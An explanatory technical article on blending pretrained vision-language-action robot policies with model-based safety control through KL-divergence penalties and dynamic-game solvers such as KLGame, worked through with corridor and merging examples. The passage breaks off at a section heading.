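# Combining pretrained robot policies with model-based safety control, and verifying them in closed loop

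## Background: learned robot policies, feedback loops and dynamic games

A robot policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers have two main ways of obtaining one. They can write equations for how the robot and its surroundings move, define failure, and compute a controller that avoids it, called a *model-based safety policy*. Or they can record people operating robots and train a large neural network to reproduce what those people did. Such networks now fold laundry and work espresso machines, tasks for which nobody has usable equations, but engineers cannot inspect the networks closely enough to rule out a dangerous movement. Much recent robotics research therefore combines the two approaches. The trained network provides the skill and serves as the *reference policy*, which the combined controller starts from or stays close to, while a model-based controller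 handles safety.

### Learning from demonstrations

The usual training method is behavioural cloning. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer logs, at each moment, the observation (camera images, joint angles) and the action. Engineers then train a network to assign high probability to the logged action given the observation. The logs are large. The training data of *CogACT2* (2026) include 946,507 episodes from one type of robot, the AGIBOT G1, totalling 2,376 hours, an average of about nine seconds each.

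Engineers build a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) by taking a network already trained on images and text and adding a part that produces robot actions. *π0* (2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, takes two or three camera images, a written command and the robot's joint angles as input. It outputs an *action chunk*, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes before the model runs again.

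Imitation learning is difficult partly because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts the average action will knock the cup over. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) addresses this by starting from random numbers and using a network to remove noise in several passes, guided by the camera image, until a usable movement remains. Different starting numbers can produce different movements, so the robot can reach round either side.

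Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion with a simpler recipe, and many current VLAs use it. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), training takes a demonstrated chunk $A$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, picks a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

The network receives the mixture, $\tau$ and the observation, and has to output $A-\epsilon$, the velocity (direction and speed) that leads from the noise to the demonstration. Training minimises the squared error of that output. In an example where the chunk is a single number, the demonstrator moved the gripper 4 cm, the noise is −1 and $\tau$ is 0.25. The mixture is then 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 4 = 0.25, and the correct velocity is 4 − (−1) = 5. Moving at 5 for the remaining 0.75 units of time leads from 0.25 to 4.

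When the robot is working there is no demonstration to mix in. The computer draws fresh noise $x_0$ and follows the network's velocity $v$ in $N$ small steps, an update that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Back to Move Forward*, write as

$$x_{s+1/N} = x_s + \tfrac{1}{N}\, v(x_s, s \mid \mathcal{K}),$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ stands for the processed images and instruction. *ScaleVLA* needs four such steps. With two ways round the cup, the trained velocity at first points somewhere between them, because the noise fits either. As the half-formed chunk drifts to one side, fewer right-hand demonstrations match it, say, and the velocity swings to the left.

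*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, a model with about five billion parameters, some four billion in the vision-language backbone and 860 million in the "action expert" that runs the flow. It takes input from up to four cameras, each with up to six frames of history. In five denoising steps it generates a chunk of 50 actions, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to the next chunk. The training data include failed attempts, labelled as such, and at run time operators prompt the model for top quality and no mistakes. The model often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from the training data, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. This is impressive generalisation, but it still means failure in 20–40% of those new cases, and the success rate does not show whether the robot dropped a towel or hit a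 bystander.

### Why such a policy is a black box

It is hard to say what a VLA will never do, most obviously because of its size. π0.7 has five billion parameters, and there are 552 billion across *ScaleVLA*. These parameters do not correspond to distances, speeds or anything else an engineer could check against the physical world.

The inputs are as much of a problem. Four colour images of 448 by 448 pixels contain about 2.4 million numbers, not counting any history. A safety claim has to hold for all the images the cameras might deliver, and nobody has a workable description of that set. For example, it is impossible to write down every picture in which a child stands near the stove as a range of pixel values.

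An engineer who logs the starting noise can replay a randomly sampled movement exactly, provided the context, parameters and solver settings stay the same. As *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) points out, the noise completely determines the chunk under those conditions. But the robot draws new noise for each chunk, so the same scene may produce a good movement one time and a poor one the next. Any claim about the policy therefore has to cover all the draws, or a stated share of them.

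Outsiders sometimes cannot get a policy's parameters. Physical Intelligence published the weights of π0 in February 2025, but in October 2026 it offered its latest models through an API with cloud-hosted inference. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) is open only to selected testers. Publishing the weights would not fix the standing weaknesses of deep robot policies, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists as poor interpretability, poor behaviour outside the training data and vulnerability to inputs deliberately altered to mislead them.

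### State, model, cost and the feedback loop

Model-based control uses an explicit state, dynamics model and cost. The *state* $x_t$ is the list of numbers needed to predict what happens next, such as the position and speed of a car on a straight road. The *dynamics model* is an equation $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$ that gives the next state from the current state and the control $u_t$, which for the car is its acceleration. The *cost* assigns a number to each state and control, high for near-collisions and low for smooth progress, and the controller picks the controls with the lowest total cost. A computer can use the dynamics model to predict the result of an action before the robot takes it. A VLA does not come with a dynamics model, and its input is images instead of a state.

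A controller runs in *open loop* if it issues commands without checking the state as it goes, and in *closed loop* if each command depends on the results of earlier ones. As Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, a chunking policy generates each chunk in closed loop, but the robot executes the actions within it in open loop. Most of the robots running π0.7 take 50 actions a second, so 15 or 25 actions last 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Somebody walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 45 to 75 cm in that time. Computation adds a further delay, and the model's training allows for up to 240 milliseconds of it.

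The feedback loop is also why a cloned policy can do well on held-out data and badly on a robot. Suppose a delivery robot learns to drive along a corridor from demonstrations that all stayed within 5 cm of the centre line. Inside that band, the policy halves any offset at each step but adds an error of 1 cm, so the offset settles at 2 cm. Outside the band, the policy had no demonstrations to learn from. Suppose its steering there increases the offset by a fifth at each step and adds the same 1 cm error. If a bump puts the robot 6 cm off the line, the offset grows to 8.2 cm, then 10.8, 14.0 and 17.8, and reaches 63 cm after ten steps. No test on recorded demonstrations would reveal this, since none of them leaves the band.

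Roboticists call this *compounding error*. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) recall that a policy which errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, multiplying the two gives one expected mistake. The bound allows 100, or one at every step, and the expected number in a sequence-prediction example they cite is about 29. Their remedy was to run the learned policy, have the expert label the states it reached, and retrain on those states as well.

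Imitation errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, as they are for robots. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for some systems, the error in operation exceeds the error on training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the physics damps out disturbances and both the expert and the imitator are smooth and deterministic. For some systems whose physics amplifies disturbances, it happens with every method that learns from demonstrations alone. These systems are worst cases constructed for the proofs, and many cloned policies work. But the theorems mean that low training error is not enough, in general, to establish that a policy will operate safely.

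Zhang and colleagues show that action chunking prevents the exponential growth of errors when the system is stable in open loop, a condition that low-level position controllers often provide. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) measured success on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, at 68.9% for a policy that chose one action at a time and 89.2% for one that used chunks. They doubt that the benefit comes from committing to a sequence, because a policy that still chose single actions, but based each on an observation from several steps earlier, reached 94.0%. Part of their explanation is that the older observation dates from before the robot had drifted as far. In their worst-case analysis, the error multiplies by $2^H$ over $H$ steps for the ordinary policy, and by $(k+1)^{H/k}$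 for chunks or delays of $k$ steps. Over 20 steps with $k=10$, that is roughly a million against 121, ignoring constants. Delay did not explain the whole benefit, since on a harder task, hanging up a tool, the policy with chunks succeeded 75.2% of the time and the one with delay 51.6%. Both methods rely on old observations, which makes the imitation more stable but is a concern for safety because it slows the robot's reaction to anything new.

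### Two cars merging

So far only the robot has been making decisions. Put a second driver on the road and the next state depends on both. Car A is on a slip road, car B is on the motorway beside it, and there is room for one of them to go first. The *joint state* holds the position and speed of both cars, the dynamics model takes both accelerations, and each car has a cost of its own. This is a *dynamic game*: several agents acting over time in one physical system. Boil it down to a single choice each, with invented costs (A's first, then B's; lower is better):

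| | B keeps its speed | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **A merges ahead** | 100, 100 | 1, 3 |
| **A waits** | 3, 1 | 5, 5 |

If A merges and B slows down, neither gains by changing its choice alone, because A would go from 1 to 5 and B from 3 to 100. This pair of choices is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The opposite pair, in which A waits and B keeps its speed, is also one. The game thus has two sensible outcomes and, much as on a real slip road, the situation alone does not determine which will occur.

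In the full game each driver has a strategy, a rule that gives an acceleration for every joint state, so that A can break off the merge if B fails to slow. A set of such rules is a *feedback Nash equilibrium* when no agent can lower its own cost by departing alone. In the notation of Lidard, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games*, with $J^i$ for the expected total cost of agent $i$, $\pi^i$ for its strategy, $\neg i$ for everyone else and a star for the equilibrium,

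$$J^i(\pi^{i*}, \pi^{\neg i*}) \le J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{\neg i*})$$

for every alternative strategy $\pi^i$ and every agent.

Safety analysis often models the same road situation as a *worst-case game* instead, in which B has no cost of its own. The analysis treats B as an adversary that does whatever harms A most, and A chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, A's worst-case cost is 100 for merging and 5 for waiting, so A waits, even though a real driver in B's position would have to accept a crash to cause the cost of 100.

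The equilibrium game assumes that B acts out of ordinary self-interest, which lets the robot join the traffic. But Lidard and colleagues note that people stray from their best action because of distraction, imperfect information or badly designed interfaces. The worst-case game assumes only limits on what the other car can physically do, not how its driver behaves. Its drawback is *conservatism*, performance lost because the safety layer rules out actions that would have been safe.

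### Measuring departure from the reference policy

To keep a combined controller near its reference policy, an engineer needs a measure of how far apart the two are. Both give probabilities over actions, and the usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new policy $\pi$ and a reference $\tilde\pi$ it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \int \pi(u)\, \log\frac{\pi(u)}{\tilde\pi(u)}\, du.$$

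The divergence is the average, over actions $u$ drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero when the policies are identical. If the reference merges 10% of the time and waits 90%, and the new policy does each half the time, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. Swapping the two policies gives 0.37, so unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the policies. If the new policy ever takes an action to which the reference gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite, which matters when no demonstrator performed the safe manoeuvre. The formula is also hard to apply in practice because it needs probabilities, whereas a flow-matching VLA produces samples, and its training objective only approximates a lower bound on the log-probability, as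 Ai and colleagues remark.

In *From Gambits to Assurances*, a research statement for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Haimin Hu (2025) wrote that policies built on foundation models, a class of broadly pretrained networks that includes VLAs, have an unprecedented ability to generalise to new domains. He also called them black boxes whose safety is hard to guarantee in closed loop, and which may adapt poorly to different users' requirements in real time. He proposed combining the pretrained reference policy with a dynamic game solver's policy by penalising the KL divergence between them. Engineers could then write safety requirements into the game and keep the pretrained model's performance. Lidard and colleagues, with Hu as joint first author, had tried this on driving.

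Hu argued that robots should have strict safety assurances under a vetted set of operating conditions, with little loss of performance. He questioned whether it is enough for an autonomous car to avoid a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time, especially if it does so only by always stopping until the person has moved. To provide strict assurances, he used a safety filter, a supervisory layer that overrides the robot's policy to guard against the worst that a nearby person might do.

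## Blending two policies by penalising departure from the pretrained one

Hu proposes penalising the KL divergence from a pretrained policy. The mathematics is easiest to follow with one robot, no other agents and a single decision. The reference policy $\tilde\pi(u)$ gives the probability that the pretrained network takes action $u$ in the current situation. $Q(u)$, computed from the dynamics model, is the cost of taking $u$ now and acting well afterwards. The engineer wants a new policy $\pi$ that has low cost and stays near the reference.

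### The objective and its solution

For one agent and one decision, the objective of Lidard and colleagues comes down to

$$J(\pi) = \sum_u \pi(u)\,Q(u) \;+\; \lambda \sum_u \pi(u)\log\frac{\pi(u)}{\tilde\pi(u)}.$$

The first sum is the expected cost and the second is the KL divergence from the reference. The positive *blending weight* $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. For continuous actions, integrals replace the sums.

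A few lines of algebra give the best $\pi$ exactly. Since $Q = -\lambda \log e^{-Q/\lambda}$, the cost can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \sum_u \pi(u)\log\frac{\pi(u)}{\tilde\pi(u)\,e^{-Q(u)/\lambda}}.$$

This would be a KL divergence if the values in the denominator added up to one. They don't, but dividing them by their sum, $Z=\sum_u \tilde\pi(u)\,e^{-Q(u)/\lambda}$, turns them into a proper policy:

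$$\pi^*(u) = \frac{\tilde\pi(u)\,e^{-Q(u)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \lambda\log Z.$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, the objective is smallest at $\pi=\pi^*$, where it equals $-\lambda\log Z$. The optimal policy is $\pi^*(u)\propto\tilde\pi(u)\,e^{-Q(u)/\lambda}$, which weights each action's reference probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the cost rises.

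Suppose a delivery robot is moving down a corridor when a door opens ahead. Its pretrained policy learned mostly from clear corridors and nearly always continues. The costs below are invented.

| | Continue | Slow down | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Cost | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Blend, λ = 1 | 0.002 | 0.548 | 0.450 |
| Blend, λ = 10 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Blend, λ = 100 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

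At $\lambda=1$ the three products are 0.90 × e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00004, 0.09 × e⁻² ≈ 0.0122 and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.0222, gives the third row. The blend's objective is about 3.8, of which 1.1 is expected cost and 2.7 is divergence. The objective would be 4.6 for always swerving, all of it divergence, and 9.2 for keeping the reference policy unchanged, all of it expected cost.

The blend multiplies the reference's odds of one action over another by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$, where $\Delta$ is how much lower the first action's cost is. A cost difference of $2.3\lambda$ therefore offsets a tenfold advantage in reference probability. In the corridor, slowing down becomes more likely than continuing once $\lambda$ falls below about 3.5. Because $\lambda$ has the same units as the cost, doubling $\lambda$ and every cost leaves the blend unchanged. A reported $\lambda$ therefore means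 little without the costs.

In the original paper, Lidard and colleagues misprint the formula for the minimum value, writing $e^{-Q}$ instead of $e^{-Q/\lambda}$, although their policy formula and proof both include the division by $\lambda$. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct version. In the corridor at $\lambda=10$, the correct formula gives a minimum of 8.8, while the misprinted one gives 38.1, which is impossible because the unmodified reference already scores 9.2.

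### Origins in KL control

Control theorists studied this objective well before large pretrained robot policies existed. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022), a survey, traces *KL control* to Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) started from a system's passive dynamics, its behaviour without control, and used the KL divergence to penalise the controller for changing them. In his simplest example, the controller can bias a fair coin that incurs a penalty of 1 for heads and none for tails. Removing heads altogether would incur too large a divergence penalty, and the best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27. The formula above gives the same number with $\lambda=1$.

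Todorov mainly wanted to make optimal control faster to compute. Ordinarily, computing the value of a state requires a search over actions, using the values of the states that follow. His method solves for the best action exactly, which removes the search and leaves a set of linear equations. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, it recovered the shortest path lengths about five times faster than dynamic programming, the standard technique.

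*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) applies the same reasoning to whole trajectories. The best controlled distribution is again the uncontrolled one weighted by exp(−cost), and the lowest achievable cost is minus the logarithm of the average of exp(−cost) over uncontrolled trajectories.

These early versions assume that the controller can freely set the probabilities of the next state. Ito and Kashima (2022) point out in *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces* that practical problems with continuous states then required approximations that lose optimality. Their method avoids approximating the dynamics. A robot cannot freely choose its next state, but it can choose any distribution over its actions. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* gives Todorov's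 derivation with a default policy in place of passive dynamics, and blending uses this form.

*Maximum-entropy control* rewards a policy for being random, and Lidard and colleagues describe it as essentially KL control with a uniform reference. With $n$ equally likely reference actions, the divergence equals $\log n$ minus the entropy of the new policy, so penalising the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. In the corridor at $\lambda=10$, a uniform reference gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.37 and 0.46 for continuing, slowing and swerving. The robot avoids the door more often than with the pretrained reference, but its policy no longer uses anything learned from the demonstrations.

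### Gaussian policies and the pillar in the middle

Steering is a continuous action, and solvers usually describe it with Gaussian distributions (bell curves). Let $u$ be how far the robot moves sideways, and let the reference have mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$. Let the cost be $Q(u)=\tfrac{k}{2}(u-m)^2$, which is lowest at $m$ and steeper for larger $k$. Then $e^{-Q/\lambda}$ is also bell-shaped, centred on $m$, and multiplying two bell curves produces a third:

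$$\mu^* = \frac{\tilde\mu/\tilde\sigma^2 + (k/\lambda)\,m}{1/\tilde\sigma^2 + k/\lambda}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma^{*2}} = \frac{1}{\tilde\sigma^2}+\frac{k}{\lambda}.$$

The new mean is an average of $\tilde\mu$ and $m$ weighted by *precision*, the inverse of variance. Suppose the reference goes straight on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m and therefore a precision of 4. The cost is lowest 1 m to the right, with $k=12$. The mean of the blended policy is then 12/(4 + 12) = 0.75 m to the right at $\lambda=1$, but only 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2 m at $\lambda=12$.

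If the reference's standard deviation shrinks to 0.1 m, its precision rises to 100, and at $\lambda=1$ the blend moves just 11 cm. A narrow reference thus keeps the robot close to its pretrained behaviour even when that behaviour is wrong, and a network can be narrow simply because its few demonstrations were similar. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) isolated this effect by fixing a reference's mean action at a level that achieved 60% of the best possible performance and varying only the variance. As the variance approached zero, the KL term and the training gradients exploded, and the performance of the policy in training stalled or collapsed. The experiment concerned training, but the same cause applies to blending at run time, since moving the mean by a distance $d$ adds $d^2/(2\tilde\sigma^2)$ to the divergence. A 1 m shift adds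 2 units with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and 50 units with one of 0.1 m.

Averaging the two means can also be dangerous. Suppose a pillar stands straight ahead, at $u=0$. The reference policy passes it on the left, with mean −1 m and precision 4. The model-based planner has found a path on the right and approximated its cost by a quadratic centred on +1 m, also with precision 4 after division by $\lambda$. Because the precisions are equal, the blend has mean 0, so its most likely action is to drive into the pillar.

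The Gaussian approximation causes this collision. A quadratic cost centred on the right-hand path has no peak at the pillar. With the true cost, $e^{-Q/\lambda}$ would be close to zero there, so the product would be too. A reference with a peak on each side of the pillar would also keep both peaks after the multiplication, with more probability on the lower-cost side. Gaussians remain popular because they make the calculation fast, and the game solver of Lidard and colleagues uses several, one for each way round.

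### Actions the reference never takes

A vision-language-action model does not output $\tilde\pi(u)$, but the formula can still be applied by sampling. A computer draws, for example, 20 action chunks from the model, calculates the cost of each with the dynamics model, and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{-Q/\lambda}$. As the number of draws grows, the distribution of the picked chunk approaches $\pi^*$. (Some methods instead use the cost to steer the denoising.) The engineer still has to supply a dynamics model and a cost, and the robot can only pick from the sampled chunks. In the corridor, there is a 12% chance that all 20 draws are "continue", in which case the robot continues regardless of the cost.

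Drawing more samples solves that problem but not the underlying one, which is that the blended policy can never choose an action that has zero probability under the pretrained policy. If $\tilde\pi(u)=0$, then $\pi^*(u)=0$ for every positive $\lambda$ and every cost function. If the pretrained policy always continued, the blended policy would too, even if continuing had a cost of a billion. Lidard and colleagues make this an explicit condition.

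The same rule is useful in KL control. Todorov noted that it stops the agent from jumping straight to the goal or making other physically impossible moves, since these have zero probability under the passive dynamics. A zero in a learned policy, however, means only that nothing like the action appeared in the training data. For example, an emergency stop is physically possible and often safe, but rare in demonstrations by skilled operators.

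A tiny probability under the reference policy is nearly as bad as zero. If the reference swerves one time in a million and otherwise continues, the cost of swerving must be 13.8λ lower than the cost of continuing before the blend swerves half the time. A Gaussian reference's density never reaches zero, but five standard deviations from the mean it is about four millionths of its peak.

*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) provides some evidence of how much this matters. Its method trains a diffusion model to propose action sequences, scores them with learned models of the dynamics and reward, and retrains the diffusion model on the best ones. In the idealised analysis, each round multiplies the proposal distribution by an exponential of the score, and the proposals provably converge on the best sequences if the initial distribution gives near-optimal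 ones positive probability. In practice, the researchers also added candidates made by nudging the best proposals towards higher scores. On a simulated two-legged walker, the average return was 5,546 with these candidates and 1,652 without them.

Repeating the multiplication also moves the policy further from the original, because $n$ rounds at weight $\lambda$ are equivalent to one round at $\lambda/n$. If a corridor robot blended at $\lambda=10$ and used each result as the reference for the next round, after ten rounds it would have the probabilities in the $\lambda=1$ row.

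One remedy for missing actions is to add them to the reference policy before blending. For example, an engineer can give 99% of the probability to the pretrained policy and 1% to braking. Braking then becomes the likelier choice once its cost is more than 4.6λ below the cost of continuing. This works only for safe actions the engineer thought of in advance.

### A penalty, not a prohibition

The reverse problem is that the blend cannot rule out any action the reference might take, because the factor $e^{-Q/\lambda}$ is positive for every finite cost. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the general result that if the reference gives every action positive probability, so does the optimum. This is an advantage in that paper, which aims to keep a text generator varied. For the corridor robot, it means that even at $\lambda=1$, the blend continues towards the door about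 once in 540 decisions. Over 100 independent decisions of this kind, the robot has a 17% chance of doing so at least once.

Raising the cost of continuing helps a great deal, because the probability of continuing falls exponentially as the cost rises. At $\lambda=1$, a cost of 17.5 reduces that probability to one in a million, but at $\lambda=10$ the same reduction requires a cost of 162. So an engineer who raises $\lambda$ to make the robot move more like its demonstrators also weakens every safety term in the cost. In a simulated race by Lidard and colleagues, a weight of 50,000 outweighed the collision cost and the car crashed. Always taking the blend's most probable action removes the randomness but doesn't guarantee safety, since at $\lambda=10$ that action is to continue unless the cost is raised.

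In their experiments, Liu and colleagues raise the weight $\lambda$ from 0.5 in open space to 5 close to an obstacle or another agent, so the robot follows the reference most closely where a collision is most likely. This makes sense if the reference performs best there. It would be dangerous for the corridor robot, because with the costs in the table, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 5 increases the probability of continuing from less than one in a million to 63%.

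An engineer can forbid an action outright by making its cost infinite. This removes the action from the reference and rescales the rest, so it acts as a hard constraint rather than a penalty. The theorem of Lidard and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes bounded costs. If every action that the reference might take is forbidden, $Z$ is zero and the formula returns no policy, so the robot needs a fallback from another source.

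### The order of the two policies

All of this depends on having the new policy first in the divergence, $D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi)$. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what happens with the reference first. They were studying AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, and found that its search rule approximately solves the problem with $D_{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi)$ as the penalty. In terms of costs, the solution is

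$$\pi(u) = \frac{\lambda\,\tilde\pi(u)}{\alpha + Q(u)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the corridor at $\lambda=1$, this gives 0.090 for continuing, 0.045 for slowing down and 0.865 for swerving. The robot swerves much more often than under the original order, and yet it also continues towards the door about fifty times as often. Probability now falls in proportion to one over the cost, not exponentially, and it would take a cost of about 900,000 to bring continuing down to one in a million.

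With the reference first, however, the new policy can adopt actions that the reference never takes. Suppose the reference's probabilities are 0.90, 0.10 and, for swerving, zero. The original order gives a policy that never swerves and slows down 99.7% of the time. The reversed order gives one that swerves with probability 0.86, because it penalises dropping the reference's actions but not adding new ones.

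Where there are two ways round an obstacle, the original order of the KL penalty suits a robot better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this order as mode-seeking because it penalises a model only where the model places probability, so the model can concentrate on one option and ignore others. If the reference goes left and right equally often, a new policy that always goes left incurs a penalty of $\lambda\ln 2$, or about 0.69λ. Under the reversed order the penalty is infinite, because the reference sometimes goes right and the new policy never does. The names for the two orders vary between papers. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), on training language models, calls the original order "reverse KL", while Grill and colleagues use "reversed" for the other one.

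AlphaZero's rule also suggests a way to choose $\lambda$. Its weight shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulated continuations, so the learned policy counts for less as the search gathers more information about the costs. A robot could use a similar rule if it could measure how reliable its cost estimates are.

### Other ways of combining two controllers

Engineers also combine controllers by averaging their actions, such as by adding half of each steering command. The average equals the blend's mean when both policies are Gaussian with equal precision, and it steers the robot into the pillar for the same reason. Choices such as "continue" and "swerve" may have no average.

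Another option is to choose which controller acts by tossing a coin. In the corridor, if the coin chooses evenly between the reference and a planner that always swerves, the robot continues with probability 0.45. Because blending multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them, a very high cost can make an action rare even when the reference takes it nearly every time.

A learned correction is a second, usually small, network whose output the robot adds to the pretrained policy's action. Engineers have to train this network, often by trial and error, and the sum can be an action that the pretrained policy would never produce. Blending requires no training, and the computer recomputes the costs at each decision, so an engineer can change a safety requirement by editing the cost function.

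When a system switches between controllers, one has full control at any moment. A controller that Lidard and colleagues used for comparison checks an overtaking plan for collisions and, if it finds one, hands the car to a policy that follows the vehicle in front. Such a switch can trigger an emergency stop that no demonstrator performed, because the stop need not be among the reference policy's actions.

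## Blending inside a dynamic game: the KLGame solver

The corridor robot decided alone, so each of its actions had a fixed cost. On a slip road, the cost of merging depends on whether the driver behind slows down, and that driver faces the same question about the merging car. Lidard and colleagues built a solver for such situations, *KLGame*, which blends a policy for every agent in a dynamic game at once. Agent $i$ has its own running cost $l^i$, reference policy $\tilde\pi^i$ and blending weight $\lambda^i$, and it minimises

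$$J^i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} l^i(x_t,u_t) + \lambda^i D_{KL}\big(\pi^i_t(\cdot|x_t)\,\|\,\tilde\pi^i_t(\cdot|x_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over everyone's actions. For any given behaviour of the others, an agent's best policy is still its reference multiplied by exp(−cost/λ). But the others' policies are blends too, and they depend on what this agent does. The solver therefore has to find policies that satisfy all of these conditions together, which makes them a feedback Nash equilibrium.

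In the example of two merging cars, the references can determine who goes first when the costs do not. The example keeps the earlier costs, with 100 for each car in a crash, and sets λ to 10 for both cars. If each reference chooses its two options equally often, the conditions have more than one solution. In one, car A merges 59% of the time and car B slows down 99.6% of the time. In another, A merges 0.4% of the time and B slows down 41% of the time. If A's reference instead merges only 10% of the time, the solution in which A usually goes first disappears.

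### A case with an exact solution

Lidard and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique when the dynamics are linear (possibly with Gaussian noise), the costs are convex quadratic functions of the state and controls, and the references are Gaussian. The equilibrium is also global, meaning no agent can do better by switching to any other strategy, however different. Each agent's policy is a Gaussian whose mean depends linearly on the state.

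Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, meet head-on in a corridor and should pass with a gap of 1 m. Each can move to its own right, and the gap is the sum of the two moves. If the gap falls short by $e$ metres, each robot incurs a cost of $2e^2$, and a sideways move of $u$ metres costs the robot that makes it $u^2/2$. Both references go straight ahead with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and so a precision of 4. At equilibrium each robot's average move is a *gain* $K$ times the shortfall, and the gains satisfy

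$$(4\lambda_A + 1 + 4)K_A + 4K_B = 4, \qquad (4\lambda_B + 1 + 4)K_B + 4K_A = 4.$$

In the brackets, $4\lambda$ is the pull of the reference, 1 comes from the cost of moving and 4 from the cost of a narrow gap. Each equation contains the other robot's gain, so the computer has to solve them together. With $\lambda_B=0$ and no gap at the start, the average moves are:

| λ for A | A moves | B moves | Gap |
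|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 cm | 44 cm | 89 cm |
| 1 | 14 cm | 69 cm | 83 cm |
| very large | 0 cm | 80 cm | 80 cm |

The more closely A keeps to its reference, the more B moves to compensate. This works if B is a robot running the same solver. If B is a person who walks straight ahead, and the solver used λ = 0 for both, A moves 44 cm and the gap is only 44 cm. If the solver had modelled the person as always going straight, A would have moved 80 cm. The λ an engineer gives to another agent is therefore an assumption about how that agent behaves, and the robot's safety depends on it.

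For several steps and larger states, the same equations become the *coupled Riccati equations*. The one for agent $i$'s gain is

$$\big[\lambda^i(\tilde\Sigma^i)^{-1} + R^{ii} + B^{i\top} Z^i B^i\big]K^i + B^{i\top}Z^i\sum_{j\ne i}B^jK^j = B^{i\top}Z^iA.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the dynamics, $R^{ii}$ is the cost of the agent's own control, and $\tilde\Sigma^i$ is the covariance of its reference. $Z^i$ measures how steeply the agent's remaining cost rises with the state. The solver starts at the last step, where $Z$ is known, finds every agent's gains, uses them to compute $Z$ one step earlier, and repeats. A second set of equations gives the constant part of each move.

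If the corridor robots have two steps to make room and only the final gap counts, $Z$ is 4 at the end and 0.25 one step earlier (with λ = 0 for both robots). Each robot then moves 17 cm in the first step and 30 cm in the second. A single planner controlling both would split the movement evenly between the steps. In the game, each robot delays some of its movement because the other will make up part of any shortfall.

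The theorem also gives the spread of each policy. With λ = 1, robot A's precision is (1 + 4)/1 + 4 = 9, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 33 cm. In the table's second row, the gap averages 83 cm, but with this spread it falls below 40 cm about one time in ten. The spread does not depend on the state, so A's moves are just as random when the other robot is close as when it is far.

As every λ tends to zero, the randomness disappears and the solution becomes the equilibrium of an ordinary game without references. As λ grows without limit, each agent follows its reference. If the references are very broad, the solution becomes that of a maximum-entropy game.

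The uniqueness result is weaker than the theorem's wording suggests, because it assumes that the Riccati equations have exactly one solution. Lidard and colleagues note this at the end of the proof, while Liu and colleagues list it among their assumptions. Anyone implementing the method should also check the signs. For references that react to the state, the printed recursion for $Z$ adds the reference's gain to the new policy's gain instead of subtracting it, so a policy identical to its reference would still incur a penalty. The constant terms contain a similar error, which Liu and colleagues repeat.

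### From the exact case to traffic

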